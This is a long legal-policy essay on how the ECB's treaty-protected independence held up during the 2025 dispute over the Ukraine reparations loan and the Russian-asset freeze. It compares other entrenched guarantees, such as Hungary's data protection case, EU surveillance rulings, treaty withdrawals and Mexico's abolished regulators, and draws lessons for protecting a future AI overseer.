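After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion that Russia's central bank kept there. Most of it was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors and settles their trades. A think-tank paper, CER's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan*, puts Euroclear's share at €193 billion. As the Russian central bank's securities matured, Euroclear received the repayments but could not pass them on, so cash piled up on its books.

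In the autumn of 2025 the Commission and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted to use this cash for a "reparations loan". Euroclear would lend about €140 billion to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine without interest. Ukraine would have to repay only if Russia paid reparations. Supporters said this was not confiscation, because Russia would keep its claim against Euroclear.

Russia's claim was also the plan's weak point. The freeze lasted six months at a time, and every member state had to agree to renew it. If Hungary refused, or if a peace agreement ended the sanctions, Russia could demand its money at once, while Euroclear would hold a claim on the EU that it could not quickly turn into cash. The member states were therefore supposed to guarantee repayment. Commission officials doubted that the states could raise the money fast enough, so they asked whether the ECB would act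 as lender of last resort to Euroclear Bank, the company's lending arm.

ECB officials told them this was impossible, according to *ECB refuses to provide backstop for €140bn Ukraine loan* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. The bank said publicly that such a proposal "would likely violate EU treaty law prohibiting monetary financing".

Lagarde defended this position before the European Parliament's economic committee on 3 December. According to the transcript, *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank* (European Parliament, 2025), she said the ECB wanted to help the Commission but could not "monetise the obligations of the Member States". She did not accept the word "refusing", since in her view the bank was simply obeying the treaty. One member pointed out that she had raised the same concerns in the committee on 6 October,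 so the Commission had some warning.

### Why a loan to Euroclear might finance governments

Article 123 forbids central banks to lend to public bodies. Euroclear Bank is a private company, and central banks lend to private banks every day, so the request at first seems to be allowed.

The ECB objected that its loan would pay the member states' bill. Suppose the sanctions lapse and Russia demands €140 billion. The states have guaranteed this sum but can raise only €40 billion in the first week. The ECB lends Euroclear the other €100 billion, Euroclear pays Russia, and the ECB gets its money back as the states gradually honour their guarantees. In the meantime, the ECB has paid €100 billion that the states owed, much as if it had lent them the money directly.

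EU law supports this objection well. A 1993 Council regulation defining the ban's terms treats "any financing of the public sector's obligations vis-à-vis third parties" as forbidden credit. The Court of Justice applied this in the Slovenian compensation case, where the central bank's money would have gone to private savers rather than the state. In Gauweiler, the Court also held that investors may not serve as intermediaries between the ECB and a government. If the ECB had promised its help in advance, Euroclear would have come close to being one, because it would have lent to the EU knowing that the central bank would replace the cash if necessary.

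Nobody seems to have published a detailed legal case for the backstop, but a lawyer could make one. Euroclear Bank would be short of cash but not insolvent, since it would own a claim on the EU backed by state guarantees. Lending to sound banks in that position is one of the oldest tasks of a central bank. The ECB accepts that national central banks may make short emergency loans against a state guarantee if the stability of the financial system is at stake, as it plainly would be here. Lagarde told the committee from memory that Euroclear had more than €40 trillion of assets in custody, and its failure could halt much of Europe's securities trading.

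This argument is better suited to an unexpected shortage of cash. Here, the shortage would have been a foreseeable result of the governments' own decision to lend the money to Ukraine, and they needed the ECB's promise to make that decision safe. The size and length of the ECB's loan would have depended on how quickly the states paid. On balance, the ECB had the better argument, although it said only that a breach was likely and no court has examined the question. A facility lasting a few days, secured by bonds that the ECB could easily sell, might have been lawful.

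LibMod's *Legal Analysis*, an opinion by an international group of lawyers, defended the reparations loan, finding that it added no substantially new risks to those the EU had already taken with its sanctions. The opinion dealt with the risk of lawsuits over the Russian assets, which is a separate issue from monetary financing.

Lagarde also commented on matters that had less to do with her mandate. Around the December summit, she said the ECB's job included determining whether the leaders' choice respected international law, according to Ukrinform's *Lagarde confident EU will agree on reparations loan for Ukraine*. The treaty does not clearly give the ECB that job. She had told the committee that respect for international law affects trust in the currency, which is true but would justify comments on much foreign policy. She also praised a revised version of the scheme for coming closer to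 international law, which Espreso's *EU Central Bank chief softens stance on Ukraine reparations loan* (2025) treated as a possible change of mind. That improvement did not affect the objection under Article 123, and the Commission was already looking for cash elsewhere.

### How the governments removed the veto on the freeze

The governments still faced the risk that one of them would end the freeze, and they also worried about the United States. A draft American peace plan would have put $100 billion of the assets into American-led projects in Ukraine, with the United States receiving half of the profits. Euronews (2025) reported fears that Washington might seek control of the money as part of a settlement with Moscow.

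On 11 December the member states' ambassadors agreed on a solution, and the Council adopted it by written vote the next day. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of the Russian central bank's assets and sets no end date. Its legal basis is Article 122(1) TFEU, which allows the Council to take "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in the supply of products such as energy. The Council decides by qualified majority under this article, so Hungary and Slovakia could not block the regulation by voting against it. The European Parliament has no vote.

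The regulation took away Hungary's veto and also made the freeze harder to end. Under the old rules, one government could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. Ending it now requires a proposal from the Commission and a qualified majority, so four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can keep it in place even if all the others want to end it. The Council is supposed to end the freeze when Russia has stopped the war and paid enough reparations, and its actions no longer seriously threaten the EU's economy. The Commission must review the situation every year, with the first review due by 31 December 2026.

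### Was this a proper use of Article 122?

The Council gives an economic reason for the freeze in the regulation's preamble. If Russia recovered the money, it could spend more on sabotage, cyberattacks and drone flights over EU countries, which would damage the economy. It could also fight for longer, forcing member states to spend more on Ukraine, refugees and their own defence. The Council notes that governments had already spent more than €365 billion between 2022 and 2024 protecting households and firms from high energy prices.

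Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp reject this reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025). Article 40 TEU separates the EU's foreign policy, where governments normally decide unanimously, from its other powers, so a measure belongs under the rules that fit its main purpose. Freezing another country's assets is a standard sanction. They point out that the new ban is almost identical to one the Council had earlier adopted as a sanction, and ask how the same freeze can first serve to punish Russia and then to protect the European economy. They also write that it was "an open secret" that the Commission wanted to avoid a unanimous vote.

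In a comment on the article, Bruno Immanuel Striebel objected that the Court of Justice had not yet interpreted the current version of Article 40 and had allowed laws outside foreign policy to pursue foreign policy aims. Leichsenring replied that such aims cannot be a law's main purpose. He added that the Council had set time limits on its earlier Article 122 measures about the war, whereas this regulation provides only for a review.

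The Court would face much the same difficulty as in Gauweiler, where it began with the ECB's own account of its aims. The regulation will probably survive if the Court begins with the Council's preamble, but the critics have the better case if it also considers why the Council changed the legal basis. The economic harm is real, but almost any serious threat to a country's security also harms its economy. If such harm is enough to justify using Article 122, a majority could use that article for much of the EU's foreign policy.

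Some governments that voted for the freeze had similar worries. Kreilinger (2025) reports in *Article 122 TFEU* that Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta put on record that the decision should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Three days after the vote, Merz suggested using the same article to approve the reparations loan.

Governments have used Article 122 increasingly often. Just Security's *The EU Discovers Emergency Powers* counts 22 uses since 2009, 17 of them after 2020, and Kreilinger counts fewer but finds the same trend. One of these uses was SAFE, a scheme adopted in May 2025 that lends member states up to €150 billion for defence. The European Parliament supports SAFE but has asked the Court of Justice to annul the regulation that created it, arguing that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis and wrongly denied Parliament a vote. Eunews reports that the Commission calls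 Article 122 the "sole and appropriate legal basis".

A Just Security article suggests that the EU's response may be "unlawful but justified". Under its proposed test for such cases, there must be a real emergency and broad agreement, and the measure must be temporary and protect especially vulnerable people. The article concludes that lending to Ukraine without using Russian assets would pass. The freeze on those assets would less easily count as temporary, since the war might last for years and Russia may never pay reparations.

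### The court challenges

In case T-150/26, the Russian central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). The bank argues that the Council needed a unanimous vote and that the freeze violates the bank's property rights, its immunity as a state institution and its right to judicial protection (Belga, *Russian central bank challenges indefinite asset freeze before EU court*). The Commission says it is fully confident that the regulation is lawful.

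Hungary brought its own action, C-186/26. The Council of the EU's *Case before the General Court of the European Union* (2026) lists it for a meeting of ambassadors in April 2026. Leichsenring and Popp think that Russia has very little chance of winning but that an outvoted member state could win. Viktor Orbán's government, which opposed the freeze, has since left office, and its successor could withdraw the action, as Poland did with a challenge to an earlier Article 122 measure.

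Neither case seems to have produced a judgment by the autumn of 2026. On 9 September the General Court did reject an older Hungarian complaint about the EU's decision to set aside roughly €1.4 billion in revenues from Russian assets for Ukraine's armed forces. According to Hromadske's *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset proceeds for Ukraine*, Hungary had no vote on that decision because it did not count as a contributing state. The Court may take a different view of Article 122.

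The freeze remains in place while the lawsuits continue. Even if Hungary's complaint succeeds, the Court can keep the annulled regulation in force until the Council replaces it. A government that loses its veto in an emergency may therefore win in court but not regain the influence it had at the time.

### The €90 billion loan

The leaders negotiated through the night of 18 December and dropped the reparations loan. Famà (2026), in *The Legal and Financial Implications of the New Ukraine Loan Scheme*, describes the loan as too risky financially, legally and geopolitically. Belgium feared having to compensate Russia, and its prime minister, Bart De Wever, had demanded unlimited guarantees from the other states. Italy also opposed the plan.

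The EU would instead borrow €90 billion from investors and lend it to Ukraine for 2026 and 2027. As in the original plan, Ukraine would repay the loan only if it received reparations. The EU kept the right to use the Russian assets for repayment later. In May 2026 the Russian central bank challenged that arrangement too, according to Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia challenges in EU court regulation* (2026).

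The unanimity rule still applied to part of this loan. Twenty-four member states took part under a procedure called enhanced cooperation, which lets nine or more go ahead with a project without the rest. But all 27 had to agree to change the EU's long-term budget so that it could guarantee the debt. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed and secured an exemption from the costs.

ECFR's *Seven things to know about the EU’s €90bn loan to Ukraine*, a think-tank commentary, estimates that without the loan, Ukraine would have run out of money for the war in the spring of 2026. In a letter to members of the European Parliament, the ECB (2026) put the EU's interest cost at about €3 billion a year from 2028, or 0.016% of the EU's economic output.

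### Why did one treaty rule hold and the other give way?

Different institutions applied the two rules. The Council applied the unanimity rule to itself, and most of its members wanted to avoid it, which a majority of ministers could do by changing the legal basis of a sanction. The decision to lend belonged to the ECB, which did not want to finance governments, and the ministers could not make that decision for it.

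The treaty also offered a way round unanimity, because lawyers could at least argue that the freeze was an economic measure under Article 122. But Article 123, which bans monetary financing, has no exception for emergencies, and a Council regulation cannot override a treaty article. If the ban had been in an ordinary EU law, the governments might well have tried to suspend it in the same week. This difference is the best evidence in the episode that treaty rank helped the ECB.

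It is also a warning to anyone drafting a treaty for an AI overseer that a government might leave the guarantee of independence untouched and rely on an emergency power elsewhere in the same treaty. Drafters could reduce this risk by stating which emergency powers do not apply to the overseer.

### How hard was the test?

The ECB's refusal did not defeat the reparations loan by itself. Germany and several other states kept supporting the plan for more than two weeks, and the Commission looked for other ways to provide emergency cash. If Belgium had received the guarantees it wanted, the loan might have gone ahead without the ECB. The refusal protected the bank's balance sheet, but its influence on the final decision is hard to judge.

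The governments could also obey Article 123 without abandoning Ukraine, because they could borrow from investors at a cost of about €3 billion a year. They would have been under much greater pressure to break the ban if investors had refused to lend, or if EU countries themselves had been fighting for survival.

No one ordered the ECB to lend. The Commission made a request without threatening to cut the bank's powers or replace its leaders, so Article 130 was barely tested. The ECB also had its own reasons to refuse. It feared harming financial stability and losing the trust of other central banks that keep reserves in euros. A bank that wanted to help might have read Article 123 more loosely, as critics say the ECB did with its bond purchases.

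Still, the refusal is some evidence that the rule works. The request served a cause Lagarde supported, came from an EU institution and arrived when Ukraine was running short of money. The ban let her refuse without arguing that Ukraine's needs mattered less than price stability.

### Rearmament and the ECB

Rearmament puts slower pressure on the ECB than the Ukraine loan did. The preamble to the freeze regulation cites a forecast that EU defence spending will rise from 1.5% of economic output in 2024 to 2% in 2027, or about €405 billion a year. Governments will borrow part of this, and the more they owe, the more they gain from low interest rates.

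Markus Ferber said at the December 2025 hearing that some people were openly calling on the ECB to cut rates or resume bond purchases to make borrowing cheaper for heavily indebted states. Lagarde replied that repairing public finances was not the central bank's job. The bank's actions are better evidence of its independence than such assurances, and in 2026 it raised interest rates twice even though governments were borrowing more for defence.

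A future conflict might concern the Transmission Protection Instrument, a bond-buying programme that the ECB created in 2022 and has never used. The ECB can use it to help a country whose borrowing costs rise more than its economy and public finances justify. One criterion is that the country complies with the EU's budget rules. Governments have relaxed those rules for defence spending, so a country could borrow heavily for weapons and still meet that criterion. If its borrowing costs then rose, the Governing Council would have to decide whether investors were panicking or had good reason to worry about the debt.

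## How have other treaty and constitutional guarantees fared under pressure?

Other entrenched guarantees have a mixed record. Judges usually ruled against governments that stayed in a treaty and broke its rules, but often too late to help the officials those governments had removed. Guarantees disappeared within months when a government could lawfully leave the treaty or had enough votes to amend the constitution, and no court could restore them.

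### The security clauses in the EU treaties

The EU treaties do not contain a general emergency power that would let a government suspend them. They have three narrower clauses on security.

The first is Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, which requires the EU to respect each country's essential functions and describes national security as "the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have often argued that EU law therefore does not apply to anything they do for national security.

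The second is Article 346 TFEU. Besides letting a state withhold information, *Article 346* (European Union, 2016) allows it to take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in connection with the production of or trade in arms.

The Court of Justice requires a government to justify its decision, even though the words "it considers" seem to leave that decision to the government. In 1999 the Court rejected Spain's claim that national security required a tax exemption for arms sales. In 2018 it ruled against Austria, which had cited the need for secrecy to justify ordering its passports from one printing company without inviting other bids. The judges accepted that passports involve security, but found that Austria had not shown that a tender with strict confidentiality rules would have been too risky. A government that suspended its central bank governor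 on secret evidence would therefore probably have to explain, at least, why it could not show the judges that evidence.

Article 347 TFEU covers war, a serious threat of war and grave internal disturbances. It requires member states to consult each other so that the measures one of them "may be called upon to take" do not disrupt the internal market. The article does not expressly permit such measures, but lawyers usually read a permission into it, because there would be little point in consulting about measures that the treaties prohibited.

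Article 348 lets the Commission or another member state take a government directly to the Court of Justice for misusing either article, and the Court rules in private. The Commission did so in 1994, after Greece closed its border to trade with what is now North Macedonia. Francis Jacobs, who later wrote the opinion in the OLAF case, advised the judges to review only very lightly whether a country faced a threat of war, because they had few objective standards for judging it. Greece lifted the embargo in 1995 and the Commission dropped the case, so the Court never decided how closely it would review such claims.

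### The Johnston case

Marguerite Johnston was a police officer in the Royal Ulster Constabulary's full-time reserve from 1974 to 1980. The force had begun to arm its male officers but not its female ones, and in 1980 the chief constable stopped renewing most women's contracts because he needed officers who could carry guns. When Johnston complained of sex discrimination, a minister signed a certificate stating that the refusal to renew her contract served national security and public safety. Northern Ireland law made the certificate conclusive, so the tribunal hearing her complaint could not question it.

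Marco Darmon began the European Court of Justice's *Opinion of Mr Advocate General* (1986) with the "disturbances of exceptional gravity" in Northern Ireland and noted that no one claimed they were over.

The Court still ruled against the certificate in *Johnston v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary*. It refused to read a "general proviso" for public safety measures into the treaty, because this might weaken the binding force of Community law and its uniform application. Governments had to rely instead on the treaty's exceptions for certain situations. The Court also held that a minister's certificate could not deprive Johnston of an effective remedy before a judge.

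Johnston could still lose. The equal treatment directive had its own exceptions, which courts must interpret strictly, as Law and Pluralism's *Marguerite Johnston v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* explains. The Belfast tribunal could still find that such conditions justified arming only men, but it had to examine the reasons and ask whether a milder measure would be enough. The judges settled the case under the directive, so they did not need to interpret the article on war and internal disturbances.

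### Could a security clause reach Article 130?

Article 130 has no exception for security, and after Johnston a government could not claim an unwritten one. The Court's later rulings on surveillance confirm that Article 4(2) TEU would not be enough by itself to justify one.

Article 346 is a poor basis for an instruction on interest rates, which has nothing to do with producing or trading arms. A government that ordered its central bank to lend to a weapons manufacturer would have a slightly better argument, but it would still have to show that the loan was necessary. It could hardly do so while it could still borrow from investors.

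Article 347 is the most serious possibility. A country under attack might order its national central bank to pay for its army and argue that the treaties allow whatever a war requires. Its opponents would reply that the article mentions only effects on the internal market, so it permits measures such as trade restrictions but not control of a central bank. No court has decided between these readings. If Jacobs was right about light review, a government plainly at war would have a fair chance of winning.

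Even on the broadest reading, these clauses free only member states from their duties. They give no government authority over the ECB and do not oblige the Governing Council to take orders. The likely result would be a Eurosystem in which one national central bank obeyed its own government and the other 20 carried on under the treaty. That would be a serious problem for the ECB, but less serious than losing its own independence.

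### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities are the EU's clearest example of technology regulators whose independence the treaties guarantee. They enforce personal data rules against companies and most government departments. Article 16(2) TFEU and Article 8(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, both binding since December 2009, require independent authorities to check compliance with those rules.

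Each article covers the subject in a single sentence and leaves terms of office, budgets and grounds for dismissal to ordinary EU legislation. A 1995 directive required "complete independence", and its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation, has set a minimum term of four years since 2018. It also allows dismissal on only two grounds, which closely resemble those for central bank governors. The Parliament and the Council could weaken these provisions through the ordinary legislative procedure, though the Court of Justice might then strike down the change under the treaty.

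In March 2010 the Court ruled against Germany (C-518/07), where state governments supervised, and could in principle overrule, the authorities that monitored private companies. Nobody had alleged that a minister had interfered. The Court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to compromise the authorities' independence, because they might show "prior compliance" by adjusting their decisions in advance to what their supervisors wanted.

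Germany had argued that in a democracy, ministers who answer to parliament must control the administration. The judges objected to scrutiny by governments but expressly allowed parliaments to appoint the heads of the authorities, define their powers and demand reports from them. Peers (2014) instead describes the defect in the German system as too much parliamentary accountability. In 1993 the German Constitutional Court had tried to confine the exception for independent bodies to monetary policy, but the 2010 ruling required much the same exception for data protection.

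Austria lost a similar case in October 2012 (C-614/10). The members of its data protection commission were legally free from instructions, but the commission's office belonged to the Federal Chancellery. Its staff were Chancellery civil servants, its managing member was a federal official with a superior, and the chancellor had a right to be informed about all of its work. Such an official might worry about promotion even if nobody gave an order. Austria complied by setting up a separate authority, and Germany changed its supervision rules. These changes were fairly easy to make because the Court had objected to reporting lines and nobody had lost a job.

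### Hungary's data protection commissioner

The Hungarian case was more serious. András Jóri became data protection commissioner in September 2008 for a six-year term. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government sent citizens questionnaires about the new constitution and social policy. According to Verfassungsblog's *Making Infringement Procedures More Effective* (2014), the forms asked for names and addresses and had barcodes that linked each person to their political opinions. In June 2011 Jóri ordered the responsible agency to destroy the data, and the agency took him to court.

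Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority and was writing a new constitution, which replaced the commissioner with a new authority. A transitional provision with constitutional rank ended Jóri's term when the constitution took effect on 1 January 2012, two years and nine months early. On the prime minister's proposal, the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead the new authority for nine years. Péterfalvi did not enforce the order about the questionnaires.

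Under the old law, only a two-thirds vote of parliament on narrow grounds could have removed Jóri against his will, and nobody used that procedure. Hungary told the Court of Justice that it had changed its model of supervision, which it said every member state may do, and had not dismissed him. It also argued that EU law protected the authority's freedom from instructions but gave no individual a right to keep the post.

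In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Hungary on 8 April. It accepted that a state may reorganise its authority, but held that the state must let the person in charge serve the full term. Otherwise every head of such an authority would work under the threat of a convenient reorganisation. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and Hungary could have adopted transitional measures for Jóri. Hungary could not rely on the provision's constitutional rank, because a state cannot use its own constitution to justify a breach of EU law.

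Hungary's most awkward argument was that reinstating Jóri would require dismissing Péterfalvi early, which would breach the same rule again. The Court answered that the steps needed to comply were a separate matter and did not prevent it from declaring a breach. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* took the ruling to imply that Jóri should return to office, but Péterfalvi kept the post.

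The declaration that Jóri's removal was unlawful therefore came less than six months before his term would have ended. The judgment awarded him no money because the case was between the Commission and Hungary. He also lost a personal lawsuit against the justice minister over remarks in parliament, according to the Hungarian government's *Tibor Navracsics wins lawsuit against András Jóri in court of second instance*.

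Unlike Latvia's central bank governor, Jóri could not go to the Court directly. The Commission wrote to Hungary within three weeks of his removal and sued that June, but it could only ask the Court to declare that Hungary had breached EU law.

The same Hungarian government also tried to push out the president of its central bank. He kept his post until his term expired, which Verfassungsblog credits to the ECB's intervention. Hungary was also seeking a loan from the EU and the International Monetary Fund, which would not begin talks until Hungary changed its central bank law. The same treaty guaranteed the data protection commissioner's independence, but no lenders pressed Hungary on his behalf.

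### The surveillance rulings of October 2020

Unlike Hungary, several governments pleaded national security in a dispute over communications data, which shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the messages. Britain required phone and internet companies to hand such data in bulk to its intelligence agencies. France and Belgium required companies to store it for a year on all their customers so that the authorities could consult it later.

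Privacy groups challenged British, French and Belgian rules that made telecoms companies store customers' data or pass it to security agencies. Governments argued that Article 4(2) TEU left the Court of Justice without jurisdiction. On 6 October 2020 the judges rejected this argument in Privacy International (C-623/17), the British case, and La Quadrature du Net (C-511/18 and others), which covered the French and Belgian rules. They held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. EU law regulates how telecoms companies handle their customers' data, so it also covers orders that make those companies store data or pass it on. If an agency taps a cable without involving a company, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply.

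The judges then decided how much surveillance EU law allows. Britain's bulk transfers to the agencies were unlawful. A general duty to store everybody's data was unlawful as a permanent precaution, and the fight against crime could not justify it. But the Court allowed such a duty if three conditions were met:

- The country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.
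- The order lasts only as long as strictly necessary, though the government may renew it if the threat persists.
- A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding can check that the threat exists and that the government has kept to the conditions.

States could also store data on particular groups or places, keep internet addresses for a limited period to fight serious crime, and collect data in real time on people suspected of involvement in terrorism.

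The rulings therefore gave governments much of what they wanted, but on conditions that judges can check. The first condition is the weakest, because few governments will ever report that no serious threat is foreseeable, and judges will rarely feel able to contradict a government that says there is one.

The French cases then returned to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The government asked it to disregard the Court of Justice's ruling as ultra vires, much as the German Constitutional Court had done with Weiss a year earlier. On 21 April 2021 the Conseil d'État refused to review whether the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. But it reserved the right to set EU law aside if applying it would leave requirements of the French constitution, such as preventing terrorism, without effective protection.

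It did not need to use that power, because it interpreted the ruling generously. It found that terrorism and espionage were a serious enough threat to justify storing everybody's data for a year, provided that the government regularly reassessed the threat. It struck down general storage for criminal investigations, but it let investigators of serious crimes order companies to quickly preserve data they already held for national security, and then use that data. In practice, the police therefore kept most of their access. In an Irish case in April 2022, the Court of Justice rejected this use of national security data to fight crime.

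Since October 2021 French governments have ordered the storage by annual decree, citing a serious and current threat. An exceptional measure that a government renews each year is hard to distinguish from a permanent one. The Conseil d'État did strengthen one safeguard by requiring a binding independent check on the use of several surveillance techniques. Previously, the prime minister could overrule the commission that supervises the intelligence services. The power to bind a prime minister is probably more useful to any overseer than a general statement of its independence.

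### Leaving a treaty

A government that no longer wants to obey a treaty may be able to leave it. Many security treaties allow withdrawal, since states would be unlikely to sign them otherwise.

| Treaty | Notice | Reasons | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article X | Three months | A statement of the "extraordinary events" | None |
| Landmine ban, Article 20 | Six months | A full explanation | Withdrawal has no effect until any armed conflict the state is in has ended |
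| TEU, Article 50 | Two years, unless the parties agree otherwise | None | The state loses all the benefits of membership |

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The country must notify the other parties and the UN Security Council, but no one else has to approve its decision.

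North Korea is the only state to have used the withdrawal clause. In February 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, demanded a special inspection because it suspected that the country was hiding plutonium. The next month, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the agency's alleged bias. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

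In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately. It claimed that it had to wait only the one day left in its earlier notice period. Other governments disputed this, and the treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea validly left. The dispute made little practical difference. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

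The case shows that an overseer that uses its inspection powers effectively risks prompting the inspected party to withdraw. The inspectors' work had raised suspicions, and their demand for access led to the first notice of withdrawal.

Five countries left the landmine ban signed in Ottawa in 1997, openly citing their security. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably. They wanted to be free to use any weapon that might help defend their borders. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave. Russia had never joined the ban, so by staying in it the five would have given up a weapon that their likely opponent was using in Ukraine.

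All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities. The three Baltic countries gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland's withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The process took 11 months from the ministers' recommendation to the last exit. None of the five broke the treaty, so there was no breach for a court to rule on.

The drafters wanted the ban to hold in wartime, so a country already in an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. The rule did not apply to the five countries that left, because no war had reached them. It did apply to Ukraine but did not bind it in practice. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was "suspending" the treaty, a step the text does not provide for.

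Leaving the EU takes longer than leaving the landmine ban treaty, and a country gives up far more. A country that left to control its central bank would also lose its access to the single market and its vote in EU decisions. The five countries that left the landmine treaty lost little besides some goodwill. Article 130 is strong in large part because a government would have to give up other benefits to escape it. A treaty that only restricted AI would lack this protection.

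### Mexico's autonomous regulators

Politicians restrained by a constitution can amend it if they win enough seats, even though it has no exit clause. Mexico gave several regulators constitutional protection, most of them in reforms of 2013 and 2014, partly to keep presidents from interfering in decisions on competition, telecommunications and access to government records.

In February 2024 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, proposed abolishing seven autonomous agencies, including the competition commission, the telecommunications institute and INAI, which enforced the laws on transparency and personal data. He argued that they were expensive, duplicated the work of ministries and served private interests, but did not claim that they endangered national security.

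Amending the Mexican constitution requires two thirds of the votes in both houses of Congress and the approval of a majority of the 32 state legislatures. In the June 2024 election, President López Obrador's party and its allies won about 54% of the vote for the lower house but well over two thirds of the seats. They were just short of two thirds in the Senate and recruited a few opposition senators. The lower house approved the abolition on 20 November, under the new president, Claudia Sheinbaum, and the Senate approved it eight days later. The state legislatures quickly followed, and the amendment appeared in the official gazette on 20 December 2024, a month after the first vote.

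The bodies had no realistic way to sue, because another amendment, adopted at the end of October, barred the courts from hearing challenges to constitutional amendments. Over the following year the government moved INAI's work to a ministry and replaced the competition and telecommunications regulators with ones closer to the executive. Legislators promised the new regulators some technical independence, partly to comply with Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada. The central bank kept its constitutional autonomy.

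A two-thirds rule protects a regulator only while the opposition holds a third of the seats, and an electoral system that favours the largest party can remove that protection in one election. Mexico also required the states' approval, but this added little protection because the same coalition controlled most of them.

### Route, time and remedy

| Case | Legal route | Time taken | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
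| Johnston | Minister's certificate | About six years from losing her job to the ruling | The tribunal could examine the reasons |
| Hungary's commissioner | New constitution | Two years and three months from removal to judgment | A declaration, without reinstatement |
| French data storage | Orders to telecoms companies | Six months from the EU ruling to the French one | New conditions, but storage continued |
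| North Korea | Withdrawal, with disputed notice | One day, by its own count | Broad sanctions after more than three years |
| Landmine ban | Withdrawal with notice | Six months for each country | None, because it was lawful |
| Mexico's regulators | Constitutional amendment | One month from first vote to publication | None, because courts could not hear challenges |

Courts outside the government's control made some difference in the first three cases, though none provided a complete remedy. In the last two, the governments followed the prescribed procedure, so there was nothing for a court to correct. Hungary and Mexico are the clearest comparison, because both used a two-thirds majority to remove a data protection regulator. A Hungarian Helsinki Committee statement on the ruling against Hungary says a research institute had warned the government that it would lose at the EU's Court of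 Justice. The government went ahead anyway, and the official it removed never returned to the post. But Hungary still had to maintain an independent authority with the powers that EU law requires, while Mexico could abolish its regulator and give the work to a minister.

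## Would an AI overseer be safer in a treaty or constitution than in a statute?

An EU treaty article would make an AI overseer much harder to abolish or instruct than a statute would. A national constitution would add protection only while the government lacked the votes to amend it, and a global treaty with a withdrawal clause would delay a determined government by little more than the notice period. Entrenchment would help least against pressure on national security grounds, because an army that has a copy of an AI system can run it without the overseer's permission, and governments tend to exempt their armed forces from agreements before signing them.

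### The overseers of 2026

Europe's nearest equivalent to an AI overseer is the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can demand documents, commission independent evaluations that include the source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the Act, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls a hybrid model in *Enforcement of the AI Act*.

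These are considerable powers, but the Office has no independence of its own. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists it as a body of the European Commission, which created it by a decision in January 2024. The treaties bar national governments from instructing the commissioners, in words much like those of Article 130 TFEU. But the commissioners can instruct the Office, and they want European companies to adopt AI. If they told it to treat a developer leniently, its staff would have no separate tenure or budget to help them refuse.

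The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog). *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that this contradicts earlier EU case law, presumably including the surveillance rulings of 2020. That claim is debatable, because the EU's legislature can choose not to regulate something that EU law could cover. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so if a developer also sells a military model to hospitals, the Act still covers the hospital use.

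Ordinary majorities can change the rest of the Act. Amendments that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) calls the postponement of duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that employers and lenders use, the most significant change. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, six days after the amendments entered into force. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments also tightened the Act by banning systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, but they show that a majority can postpone AI rules in a little over eight months.

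The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

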